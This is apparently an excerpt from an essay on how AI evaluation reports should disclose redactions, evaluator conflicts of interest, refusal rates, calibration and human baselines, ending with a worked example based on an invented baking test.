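METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how redactions can be disclosed. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls on companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. Such disagreements show readers uncertainty that a margin of error leaves out.

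Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about whether they recently left one or have a job offer. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. An evaluator in that position might read an ambiguous result generously, and a well-calculated interval would not correct for that.

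AEF-1 is mostly about whether readers can trust the evaluator. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives more detail on the statistics. It covers the number of runs, the uncertainty, the human baseline, the effect of refusals, the evidence that would overturn the developer's conclusion, and the time available to interpret the results before release. A report with badly flawed evaluations can still meet the standard if it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. STREAM's checklist has no item on the model's confidence.

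Some details of hazardous tests have to stay private. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, summarises guidance from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive chemical and biological details. Sample counts, refusal rates and calibration figures do not help anyone build a weapon, so a report can normally include them. For a hazardous-knowledge test, it should state:

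1. The number of questions and samples per question, the average score, and whether its margin of error covers new questions or only reruns of the same ones. If the report gives a best score, it should also give the number of attempts.
2. The refusal rate, what counted as a refusal, which safeguards were on, and the score both with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as wrong.
3. How the evaluator obtained the model's confidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers. If nobody measured confidence, the report should say so.
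4. Who the human test-takers were, how many there were, what help and time they had, how much their scores varied, and whether they answered the same questions as the model.
5. The threshold, when the evaluator chose it, which end of the interval governs the decision, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

For an invented baking test, the main findings could fit into a short paragraph:

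> The model answered 300 questions once each and scored 24% (95% interval for new questions: 19–29%). It refused none. Its average stated confidence was 45%, so it was overconfident by 21 points. However, its 150 most confident answers were right 38% of the time, and the rest only 10%. Forty professional bakers answered the same questions without AI and averaged 22% (95% interval: 17–27%). Before the test, we decided to test further unless the upper end of the model's interval was below 22%. It was 29%, so we will now test whether novices bake better bread with the model's help.
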